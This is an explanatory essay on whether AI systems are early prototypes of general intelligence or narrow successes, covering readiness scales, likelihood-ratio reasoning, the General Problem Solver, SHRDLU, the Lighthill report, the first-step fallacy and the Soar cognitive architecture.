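# Are current AI systems early prototypes of general intelligence, or narrow successes?

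## The claim, and what would make a system a prototype

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't built or trained for. The founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build such a machine. But the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that until very recently, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow, meaning competent only in the domain it was built or trained for. By his criterion, if the context or specification of a task changes a little, a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it performs as well as it did.

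Breadth is separate from skill, so a superhuman score in one domain is no evidence of breadth. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives pocket calculators as an example of something superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

Some people think it would take little work to get from existing narrow systems to a general one. A commenter on an online forum, writing when the field was by their count almost sixty years old, claimed that researchers had already worked out most of the components of AGI, such as planning algorithms, logic engines, pattern extractors and evolutionary search (which generates many candidate solutions and keeps the best). According to the commenter, only a small amount of integration remained, and usable designs for it already existed. The commenter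 thought a few people who knew what they were doing could finish the job on ordinary computers within a few years.

The 2026 version of the claim is that the AGI era has begun. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing on the new model with the words quoted in its title. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. OpenAI's Charter also uses a different definition of AGI from the one above: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a standard of economic output, so a system might conceivably meet it by doing a great many familiar jobs well and still fail at a task nobody had prepared it for.

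In the forum commenter's version, generality would come from assembling many specialised parts, whereas in the 2026 version most of it is supposed to be in one trained network already. Both versions treat existing systems as prototypes of general intelligence.

### What counts as a prototype

A prototype is a working early version whose basic method carries over to the finished thing. The second condition is harder to meet, because many devices work but use a method their makers have to abandon when they try to build something bigger.

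NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* is a nine-level scale of technological maturity, and its descriptions for software fit the present question fairly well. At level 3, developers check critical properties using components they have not yet integrated. At level 4, they integrate the key components and validate them in a laboratory. Level 5 requires an end-to-end system that meets its predicted performance in a relevant environment, and documentation of what scaling up will require. Engineering feasibility counts as fully demonstrated only at level 6, where prototype software runs on "full-scale realistic problems". For hardware, level 6 requires a prototype that "adequately addresses all critical scaling issues".

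A recent adaptation for AI, *RAIL* (2026), likewise separates its nine levels mainly by the environment the evidence comes from. It uses the word "prototype" more strictly, placing an actual system prototype at level 7 and requiring it to work in the operational environment, for instance in a field trial or on live data. By either standard, a program that has run only on puzzles its developers chose is somewhere around level 4, however well it scores.

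NASA's level 4 requires developers to define the environment in which the finished system will run. They can do that for a satellite instrument, but not completely for general intelligence, because its definition includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The nearest substitute is to see how a system performs on tasks its developers didn't plan for.

### The inference in four steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning from present systems to general intelligence goes like this:

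1. The components work separately.
2. An architecture combines them.
3. The combination works on toy problems.
4. Therefore the rest is engineering.

Step 1 assumes that each component has the ability it is named after. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revives a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. A benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title tests a very limited version of that ability, and many such benchmarks let a machine score well through shortcuts, which are statistical regularities in the data that lead to the right answer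 without the skill. A component with an excellent score may therefore lack the ability that the larger design needs from it. Step 1 also assumes that the list of components is complete, which cannot be established by testing the components on the list.

The architecture in step 2 is usually a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for how memory, learning, perception and decision work together across tasks. Current language-model systems do part of this job with a harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop for acting. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly distinguishes models from AI systems in its glossary, where a model needs additional components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

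Step 2 assumes that the parts can use one another's output. Suppose an image recogniser returns the label "cup" with 80% confidence, but the logic engine that receives it accepts only statements that are true or false. Someone has to decide how to handle the other 20%, and that decision is not part of either component. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) rates a whole system at the lowest level of any of its components, so nine mature components and one immature one make an immature system. The method of combining them should count as a component too, and it is often the newest one.

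A toy problem, in step 3, is a small, fully specified task that researchers use to test or display a method. Toy problems are useful because they isolate one feature of a complicated situation and allow a fair comparison between two algorithms. The assumption in step 3 is that a toy problem keeps what made the original problem difficult, but often it may not. In a fully specified task, someone has already listed the objects that matter, the permitted moves and the conditions for success. Outside the laboratory, working those out can be most of the task.

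Step 4 assumes that the remaining progress is of the same kind as the progress already made. Mitchell counts this among four fallacies in thinking about AI (the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the "first-step fallacy"). Her argument relies on the field's record of disappointed predictions. That record does not prove that narrow intelligence can't develop continuously into general intelligence, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from anyone who claims this is happening. The word "engineering" suits a project like a settlement on Mars, which is enormously hard but has subproblems that planners can already list, such as rockets, fuel supply and life support. There is no agreed list of subproblems for general intelligence.

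The 2026 version of the claim depends less on step 2, because one network does the work of many components. It still depends on the last two steps, with benchmarks in place of toy problems.

### When a toy result is evidence

A result supports a hypothesis only if the result is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has this as the weak likelihood principle. For the present purpose, the hypothesis is that a research programme is on the path to general intelligence, and the alternative is that it is a dead end. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

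likelihood ratio = P(result, if on the path) ÷ P(result, if a dead end)

The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A prior probability of 10% that a programme is on the path is odds of 1 to 9. If a programme on the path would solve a certain toy problem 96% of the time and a dead-end programme would solve it 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.2. Success changes the odds to 1.2 to 9, which raises the probability only to about 12%. A programme on the path might pass a harder test, on tasks unlike any the designers had in mind, only 45% of the time, but a dead-end programme would pass it only 5% of the time. The ratio is then 9, so passing changes the odds to 9 to 9 and raises the probability to 50%.

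| Result | If on the path | If a dead end | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the toy problem | 96% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Fails the toy problem | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Passes on unfamiliar tasks | 45% | 5% | 9 | 50% |
| Fails on unfamiliar tasks | 55% | 95% | 0.58 | 6% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. An easy test is mainly useful for eliminating programmes that fail it. Passing the harder test is stronger evidence that a programme is on the path, even though most programmes on the path would fail it.

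The history that Mitchell recounts suggests that dead ends often solve toy problems. Neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s did well on relatively simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, often could not cope with new situations. We would also expect dead ends to solve toy problems because researchers choose these problems themselves and can keep adjusting a program until it succeeds.

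Many small successes add up fully as evidence only if they are independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and raise a probability of 10% to about 41%. But ten puzzles of one type, solved by one team with one program, are far from independent. Once the program has solved the first few, it will probably solve the rest whether or not the approach leads to general intelligence.

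The starting figure of 10% is open to dispute. Someone who starts at 1% would reach only about 8% after the harder test. But people who disagree about the prior can still agree about the ratio, which is the part that depends on the design of the test.

### Four questions about any result

To raise the ratio, researchers need a test that a dead-end programme would probably fail. Four questions help show whether a result came from such a test.

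1. Who supplied the representation and knowledge for the task? If a programmer turned the task into a tidy set of symbols and rules before the program started, the programmer may have done the difficult part. Mitchell's account of expert systems is a case in point. The specialists who wrote the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down, so the programs did not have it.

2. Does the same system, unchanged, handle tasks it was not built for? This is the direct test of generality, and "unchanged" is the word to watch. A team that adds a module or retunes the settings for each new task has shown that the team is versatile. A related idea is transfer, which means doing better on a new task because of what the system learned on another.

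3. How do cost and error grow as the task grows? A planner that tries every sequence of moves, with ten options at each step, faces 100,000 sequences for a five-step task and ten billion for a ten-step task. Faster computers help little against growth of that kind. Errors compound as well: a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Both systems can look excellent on a small problem.

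4. Does the result survive removal of the architecture? Researchers call the removal of one part, to see how much of the result depended on it, an ablation. If a single component solves the toy problem alone, the success is no evidence for the design that surrounded it. It might still be evidence for the component. The effect of a harness can be large: Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar game-like environments when the setup let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the setup discarded that reasoning after every move. The model was the same in both runs.

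### Judging a programme over time

These questions concern one result at a time, but a programme may produce results for decades. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, proposed a test for the longer run, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). A research programme has a hard core of central claims that its adherents refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they may legitimately revise when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something novel and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet decades ahead. It is degenerating if the new theories predict nothing new, or if their novel predictions keep failing and adherents merely explain the failures afterwards. For an AI programme, the natural counterpart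 of a novel prediction is success, announced in advance, on a kind of task that earlier versions and rival methods could not handle. Another demonstration on the old kind of task would not count. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies Lakatos's test to neural-network models of the brain, lists repeated confirmation of very similar ideas among the signs of degeneration. When a machine learning method fails, its supporters may blame a shortage of computing power or data, a habit that *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) compares to the defence of a hard core that Lakatos described. Sometimes they are right. Neural networks stalled for years, and then, as Mitchell relates, large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods let them solve many problems that had defeated earlier systems. Lakatos set no time limit within which a programme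 must deliver, and according to *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024), a programme's condition mostly becomes clear in hindsight. Thirty years of only toy results are therefore evidence against a programme, but they do not prove that it will fail.

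## The General Problem Solver and the blocks world

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS. It grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in logic. Newell (1963) acknowledged in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the name was partly an aspiration, since the team wanted one program to handle a wide range of tasks. Simon had larger hopes for the field. Mitchell quotes his 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

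### Means-ends analysis

GPS treated a problem as a set of states connected by operators. Anderson (1993) explains both terms with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. A state is one arrangement of the discs on the pegs. An operator is an action that changes one state into another, in this case moving a disc. Its preconditions are what must be true before it can be applied.

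The program chose its operators by means-ends analysis, which goes like this:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and note the differences. If there are none, stop.
2. Pick the largest difference, meaning the one that the programmer has ranked as most important.
3. Find an operator that reduces this difference.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and return to step 1. If they don't, make them a subgoal, and work on the subgoal by the same four steps before trying the operator again.

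In the Tower of Hanoi, all the discs start on one peg with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them to another peg. Only the top disc on a peg can move, and no disc may go on top of a smaller one. With three discs there are only 27 states, as *Learning to Search* notes, because each disc can be on any of three pegs (3 × 3 × 3).

Suppose three discs start on peg A and have to get to peg C, with peg B empty. The largest difference between the start and the goal is the position of the large disc, so the program selects the operator that moves it from A to C. This operator can't apply yet because the other two discs are in the way, so the program adopts the subgoal of moving the medium disc to B. That move requires the small disc to be on neither A nor B. Moving the small disc to C has no unmet preconditions, so the program makes that move first.

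| Move | Reason | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | large, medium, small | | |
| 1. Small to C | lets the medium disc move | large, medium | | small |
| 2. Medium to B | uncovers the large disc | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to B | clears peg C | large | medium, small | |
| 4. Large to C | removes the largest difference | | medium, small | large |
| 5. Small to A | lets the medium disc move | small | medium | large |
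| 6. Medium to C | removes the next difference | small | | large, medium |
| 7. Small to C | removes the last difference | | | large, medium, small |

The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* gives seven as the minimum number of moves. The program makes no mistakes here, mostly because the programmer ranked the discs well, which supplied a good part of the solution. If the programmer had ranked the small disc first, the program would have put it on C at once and then had to take it off again to make room for the others.

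### What the programmers supplied

Newell's guide gives the size of each part of GPS, so we can estimate how much of the program was general. The core, which took up 4,700 words of computer memory, contained the problem-solving methods and referred to objects, operators and differences only in the abstract. For each kind of task, a programmer had to write a separate part called a task environment. This version of GPS had only two complete task environments. The one for symbolic logic took 2,100 words. The other took 900 words and was for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

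A task environment specified the notation for the objects and listed the operators. It also listed the differences that GPS could detect, ranked them by importance and included the routines for detecting them. A "table of connections" listed the operators relevant to each difference. For the river puzzle, Newell needed a special routine to carry out the crossings because they did not fit the format he had used for the rules of logic. The programmer thus supplied nearly everything used in steps 1 to 3 of means-ends analysis, while the core managed the hierarchy of goals.

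This was still a partial success. The same core worked on both logic and the river puzzle, and in 1969 George Ernst and Newell described a later version that handled eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi. But people had to write a task environment for each new kind of problem, and the program's work on one task did not help it with another. When GPS changed tasks, a routine blanked out the cells that held the old task environment so that it would not interfere with the new one.

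### SHRDLU and the micro-world strategy

While GPS applied one method to many tasks, some researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose very small subjects and tried to give a program nearly all the abilities a person would need to deal with them. The best-known result is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970. It accepted typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved these objects with a simulated hand.

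When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU worked out what "the one" and "it" referred to and carried out the command. If a user asked for "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. It could explain an action by going back through its record of goals and subgoals. A user could also define a new word, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then ask for one.

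SHRDLU turned each sentence into a small procedure and ran it on a database of facts about the table, which helped with ambiguity. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on it. SHRDLU could check the database to see which reading fitted.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called a subject like the blocks world a micro-world. They conceded that it was so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. Physicists also learn a great deal by simplifying, for example by ignoring friction. Researchers hoped to build many micro-worlds, make them more realistic, and eventually connect them into something like everyday knowledge.

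The method did not carry over, largely because it relied on features that only a micro-world has. SHRDLU's database contained every fact about the table, so the program could treat anything missing from it as false. It had only a few objects to check when a phrase was ambiguous, and Winograd defined each word only in terms of categories he had chosen for blocks. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it would answer questions about them correctly. Simon later pointed out that it tested ownership just by looking for a tag marked "owned". The program had no representation of how people come to own things, or why it might matter to ask before moving somebody else's box.

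To give SHRDLU a fuller concept of ownership, Winograd would have needed to add facts about buying, borrowing, theft and promises, each of which depends on further facts. This was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's main objection to the strategy. He argued that the subjects of everyday life are not self-contained, so programmers cannot model them separately and combine them later. Physicists can add friction back into their equations, but there was no comparable procedure for extending the blocks world to cover a shop. Winograd himself came to reject the approach, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book criticizing its assumptions.

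Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) describes AI as a field that takes on one task after another, starting with crude programs and then refining them. Programs can improve at each task in this way without becoming any better at moving from one task to another.

### Combinatorial explosion

Programs of this period also had trouble with larger versions of the tasks they could already do. If a program has *b* options at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, the number of sequences it may have to examine is *b* to the power of *d*. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. The table below gives the resulting numbers for a program that examines every possibility at a million positions per second, counting each player's move separately.

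| Moves ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 107,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could look less than two moves further ahead in the same time.

The usual remedy for combinatorial explosion is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that lets a program ignore most of the possibilities. Means-ends analysis is one. In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi there are never more than three legal moves, so a blind search might examine up to 2,187 sequences of seven moves (3 to the power of 7), whereas means-ends analysis goes straight to the right one, but only if it has a good ranking of the differences. In GPS that ranking belonged to the task environment, so the general part of the program could not limit the search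 without the specialised part.

James Lighthill, a distinguished hydrodynamicist from outside the field, emphasized this problem in his 1973 report on AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he describes the report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He divided the field into advanced automation (category A), computer-based study of the brain (category C), and the work on robots and general problem-solving that was supposed to connect the two (category B).

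According to the encyclopaedia entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill judged category B a failure. He found the attempt to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and observed that chess programs played no better than human amateurs. General algorithms quickly became too slow because of the combinatorial explosion, and then needed detailed heuristics for each problem. He expected researchers to abandon category B within 25 years. Mitchell writes that this report and a similarly negative one in the United States led to sharp cuts in funding.

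The AI pioneer John McCarthy was unimpressed by the scholarship, remarking in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. Lighthill's diagnosis of general search was nevertheless sound, and it fits what Newell had to do to make GPS work. Lighthill's forecast was poor. Researchers did not abandon the goal, and in 1997, within the 25 years, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second, with special chips and a great deal of chess knowledge from its designers. Faster hardware therefore helped overcome the explosion in chess, but the resulting machine could only play chess.

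### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that programs like GPS and SHRDLU skipped the hardest part of the problem. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he gave the example of a chair, which early AI programs described as something a person can sit or stand on. A real chair also has a colour, a weight, a back and perhaps a coat hanging over it, and whoever wrote the description had already decided that none of this mattered. Brooks argued that such abstraction is the essence of intelligence, and that a program given the finished abstraction has little left to do but search.

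The Tower of Hanoi illustrates his point. GPS received symbols for three discs and three pegs. A child seeing the wooden puzzle for the first time has to notice that size matters and colour doesn't, and see where one disc ends and the next begins. Simon was fairly open about leaving this out. Mitchell quotes Simon's claim that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, roughly the time it takes to recognise your mother.

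Programs can find some abstractions themselves, which partly answers Brooks's objection. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* describes an automatic method that generates simplified versions of the puzzle and exponentially reduces the search space. This helps with combinatorial explosion, but the method starts from a puzzle that someone has already put into symbols. Later neural networks are a better answer because they learn to recognise objects from raw images. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the programs of the 1960s and 1970s than to AI in general.

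Brooks instead built robots that responded to their sensors through layers of simple behaviours, without a central model of the world. Reviewers were hostile at first, and Brooks recalls in *Peer Review* that he pinned their rejections to his office door. The approach led to the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which had sold over 30 million units by the time he wrote. A Roomba copes with real, untidy rooms, which SHRDLU could not have done, but it is also a narrow system.

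### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the reasoning that made early programs look so promising. Calling a result the first step towards a goal assumes that a path to the goal exists and that the result lies on it. But a method can make progress towards a goal and still be unable to reach it, and limited early success may not reveal a serious obstacle further along.

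Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and thought he saw such an obstacle there. In his well-known example, a child finds his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". To translate "pen", one has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. He doubted that anyone could give a machine all the ordinary knowledge that translation requires.

Dreyfus used the idea to criticise AI as a whole. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he described the fallacy as assuming a continuum with AI at the end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense, and he later called this research programme "degenerating", a term he took from Lakatos.

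Mitchell restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her more recent examples are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people greeted as steps toward general intelligence. Her version makes it easier to see the questionable assumption that a gain in skill is also a gain in breadth.

### Replies to the fallacy

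In an early and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accuses Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed. When Newell and Simon reported technical difficulties with particular programs, Papert says, Dreyfus declared them absolute obstacles for all programs. For example, Dreyfus assumed that a computer can find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and concluded that the task must take too long.

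Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Even if existing computers were too small for a task, one could ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would manage it. History supports Papert, at least on chess. A chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press, and Deep Blue's victory owed a lot to computing power.

Papert's reply to the charge of stagnation is weaker. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of his own day worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. He thought the appearance of specialised problems in AI was also a sign of maturity. But the aviation engineers of 1968 knew that aeroplanes could fly. AI had no equivalent of the first aeroplane, a machine with even feeble general intelligence, and the dispute was over whether its programs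 were early versions of one.

Another reply is that early failure shows only that nothing has worked yet. People failed to build flying machines for centuries before they succeeded. This argument is reasonable for AI in general, which includes untried methods, but weak for a particular method, such as means-ends analysis or micro-worlds, once years of work on it have produced only toy results.

The most important reply is that early success can still be evidence of later success, even though Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that it is no guarantee. The monkey's climb is no evidence because monkeys climb trees whether or not anyone is ever going to the moon, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Judging by height alone would have been misleading. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, but the method carried over, and liquid-fuelled rockets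 took astronauts to the moon 43 years later.

GPS was some evidence for a general way of organising goals, but very little for general intelligence, because people had supplied the knowledge for every task. SHRDLU was evidence that a program could combine grammar, planning and factual knowledge when the facts were few and complete. Neither result was much more likely if the approach led to general intelligence than if it didn't.

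The argument has since moved to language models. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson with examples from January 2025, Bergstrom and West use the term for the belief that recent progress makes greater progress inevitable. They imagine an enthusiast who admits that the models can't do mathematics, can't write good scientific papers and often make things up, but is sure they will only get better. Bergstrom and West expect fundamental limits instead. They think the models will have trouble with rare situations, such as an overturned lorry in front of a self-driving car, and will perform worse as they train on text from earlier models.

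The mathematics example is now out of date. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, earning a gold-medal score. This does not resolve the other concerns about scientific papers, invented facts, rare situations and training on machine-written text.

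Bergstrom and West could fairly answer that the progress in mathematics was never inevitable. But someone who in early 2025 merely thought it probable, based on earlier progress, would have been right and committed no fallacy.

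## Soar: a cognitive architecture tested over four decades

In the early 1980s Newell began another attempt at a general program, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom at Carnegie Mellon University. Laird and his colleagues still develop this cognitive architecture, which has one of the longest test records of any design for general intelligence.

### Newell and Simon on unified theories

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) explained why he wanted a single design for all of cognition. He admired the psychology papers he had to comment on but couldn't fit them together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. New experiments kept adding to both lists but settled little.

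Newell put part of the blame on the theories, which described a memory store or a mental operation but left out the control structure that determines what operation comes next. A psychologist without a theory of control could make up a new procedure for each task and so explain almost any result. One of Newell's remedies was to build a single system that would follow the instructions for many different experiments. He argued for this at length in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, on the grounds that a single mind handles all these tasks.

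Newell's argument also counts against the forum commenter, who thought little integration work remained. If Newell was right, the control structure is a large part of the problem, and perfecting the components one at a time will not produce it.

Simon, who had built GPS with Newell, preferred smaller theories. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) contrasted "unified" systems like Soar with his own "models of middle range", each of which covered one broad kind of thinking. GPS modeled problem-solving, and a program called EPAM modeled verbal learning. Simon also did not want a separate microtheory for every phenomenon, so he and Newell mainly disagreed about how much one program should cover.

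Simon's position has the advantage that narrower models are easier to test. A Soar agent's behavior depends on both the architecture and the knowledge someone put into it, and it can be hard to tell which explains a success. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) raises a related problem, irrelevant specification. A program won't run until its author has filled in many details that aren't part of the theory, and any of them might affect the result. The article concludes that Newell had not dealt with this adequately, though it does not rule out unified theories.

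### The decision cycle

Soar's memories, decision procedure and learning mechanisms are the same for every task. The knowledge differs from one agent to another, and much of it consists of if-then rules. A working memory holds a description of the current situation, and the agent acts by choosing operators, as GPS did. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cycle with five phases:

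1. Input. Data from the sensors and from long-term memory enter working memory.
2. Elaboration. Every rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory fires, all in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions, for example that an object less than 8 inches away is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or add preferences among them, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C".
3. Selection. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure goes through the preferences and picks one operator.
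4. Application. The rules for that operator change working memory or create a command for the motors.
5. Output. The commands go to the motors or other modules, and the cycle starts again.

Sometimes a Soar agent reaches an impasse, meaning its rules can't complete a cycle. They may propose no operator, propose several without determining which to choose, or be unable to carry out the one selected. Soar then creates a substate, which works as a subgoal, and runs the same cycle there to find the missing knowledge. The agent might plan ahead, search its memory or ask a person. GPS also set subgoals, through means-ends analysis, but Soar's can come from any gap in the knowledge needed to act.

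### An impasse with three blocks

Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Its programmer has written a rule that proposes any legal move that puts a block where the goal requires it. The rule proposes two moves, A onto B and B onto C. If no other rule ranks one above the other, the agent reaches an impasse.

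In the substate, the agent simulates both moves. If it puts A onto B first, B is no longer clear and can't go onto C. If it puts B onto C first, it can then put A onto B and finish the tower. The agent therefore adds a preference for moving B onto C. This resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate.

Soar also saves the result for later use, through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and finds the facts outside the substate that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Variables replace the particular blocks, so the new rule is roughly to prefer moving y onto z if the goal is to have x on y and y on z, all three blocks are clear, and both moves are available. The next time the agent builds such a tower, even from different blocks, the rule fires during elaboration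 and there is no impasse.

GPS had no equivalent. But the programmer still supplied the description of the blocks, the proposal rule and the rules for simulating a move. Whether the new rule helps with a tower of four blocks depends largely on how the programmer wrote down the goal.

Chunking is also limited, as Laird acknowledges, to substates whose decisions come out the same way every time. Soar therefore does not use it when an agent chooses by numerical estimates of future reward. Soar adjusts those estimates through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards and penalties.

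### Expensive chunks

A rule that saves an agent from planning can still slow the agent down, because Soar has to check the conditions of its rules against working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes Soar's working memory as having no limit on the number of elements, so there can be a great many combinations to check.

An agent might, for example, plan a route through six doorways in a building where every room has doors to four others. While planning, it uses preferences to choose promising rooms. The rule it learns may specify only that the first room connects to a second, the second to a third, and so on. To find every match for that rule, Soar has to follow all four doors from each room, which brings back the combinatorial explosion that the agent avoided while planning. A route of six doorways gives 4,096 possible chains (4 to the power of 6), and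 a route of twelve gives almost 17 million.

Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom analysed these "expensive chunks" in 1990. Their solution was to restrict how programmers could represent a situation, so that each attribute of an object had only one value. In the building, a room would need separate attributes for its north, east, south and west doors instead of four values for "door". A condition that mentions the east door then has only one possible match, so six doorways need only six checks. However, the rule now covers only routes with the same sequence of directions, and the agent has to learn more rules to cover the rest.

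A large number of rules can also slow a system down, even if each one takes little computation to match. In the 1990s Robert Doorenbos improved the algorithm that matches rules to working memory, which let Soar programs learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down much. Laird explains that matching gets considerably slower as working memory grows, so Soar keeps most facts outside it and retrieves them when needed.

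According to Laird, creating chunks now takes minimal time compared with the time they save, and Soar can make decisions in about 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in long-term memory. Engineering therefore solved much of this problem, which supports the people who expected it to. That engineering work made learned knowledge faster to use, but it did not widen the range of things an agent could learn.

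### Puzzles and simulated pilots

Soar's early tests included many of the puzzles that researchers had used for GPS and its contemporaries, such as the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, and the blocks world. Another was the water jug problem, in which the solver must measure out an exact amount of water with unmarked jugs. People wrote the states, operators and goal for each puzzle, but nobody had to program a separate search method for each one. Different methods of looking ahead arose from the same cycle, depending on what the agent knew about evaluating a position.

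The largest test was TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated military pilots that researchers began developing in 1992. In 1997 it took part in Synthetic Theater of War, a 48-hour exercise run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that included training for serving personnel. TacAir-Soar flew aeroplanes, and a related system called RWA-Soar flew helicopters. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999), TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. It coordinated with people and other simulated pilots and could accept new orders in flight.

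The agents had to act in real time while other aircraft did unexpected things, and the navy used the system at its Oceana air station. Experts judged the agents by whether their manoeuvres, use of weapons and radio messages fitted a plan that a human pilot might follow.

However, people had written the knowledge behind that performance. In 2022, Laird put TacAir-Soar at more than 8,000 rules and called it and its helicopter counterpart the largest Soar systems ever built. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* describes the innovation as "primarily a matter of scale and integration", which seems right. TacAir-Soar is good evidence that Soar can combine planning, communication and quick reactions in one agent when somebody has supplied the knowledge for all of them. By NASA's scale it was a mature technology for training pilots, but it was a narrow system and is weak evidence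 of generality, because rules about intercepting aircraft are of little use for anything else.

### Teaching games to Rosie

Rosie, an agent in development by Laird's group since 2011, is a better test of generality because it learns new tasks from instruction in English. Its predecessor was Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot in a room with blocks, buttons and a light. According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, the robot did not at first know how to do anything as complex as picking up a block, and a person taught it the steps.

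To teach Rosie a game, an instructor explains the goal, the legal actions, the conditions for failure and the meaning of any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie connects the words to the objects in front of it, asks about anything ambiguous, and builds a symbolic representation of the rules. It can then look for moves that lead to the goal. Kirk and Laird (2016) tested Rosie on 17 games and puzzles. They raised the number to 40 in *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2019), and by 2022 it was over 60, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and several kinds of solitaire.

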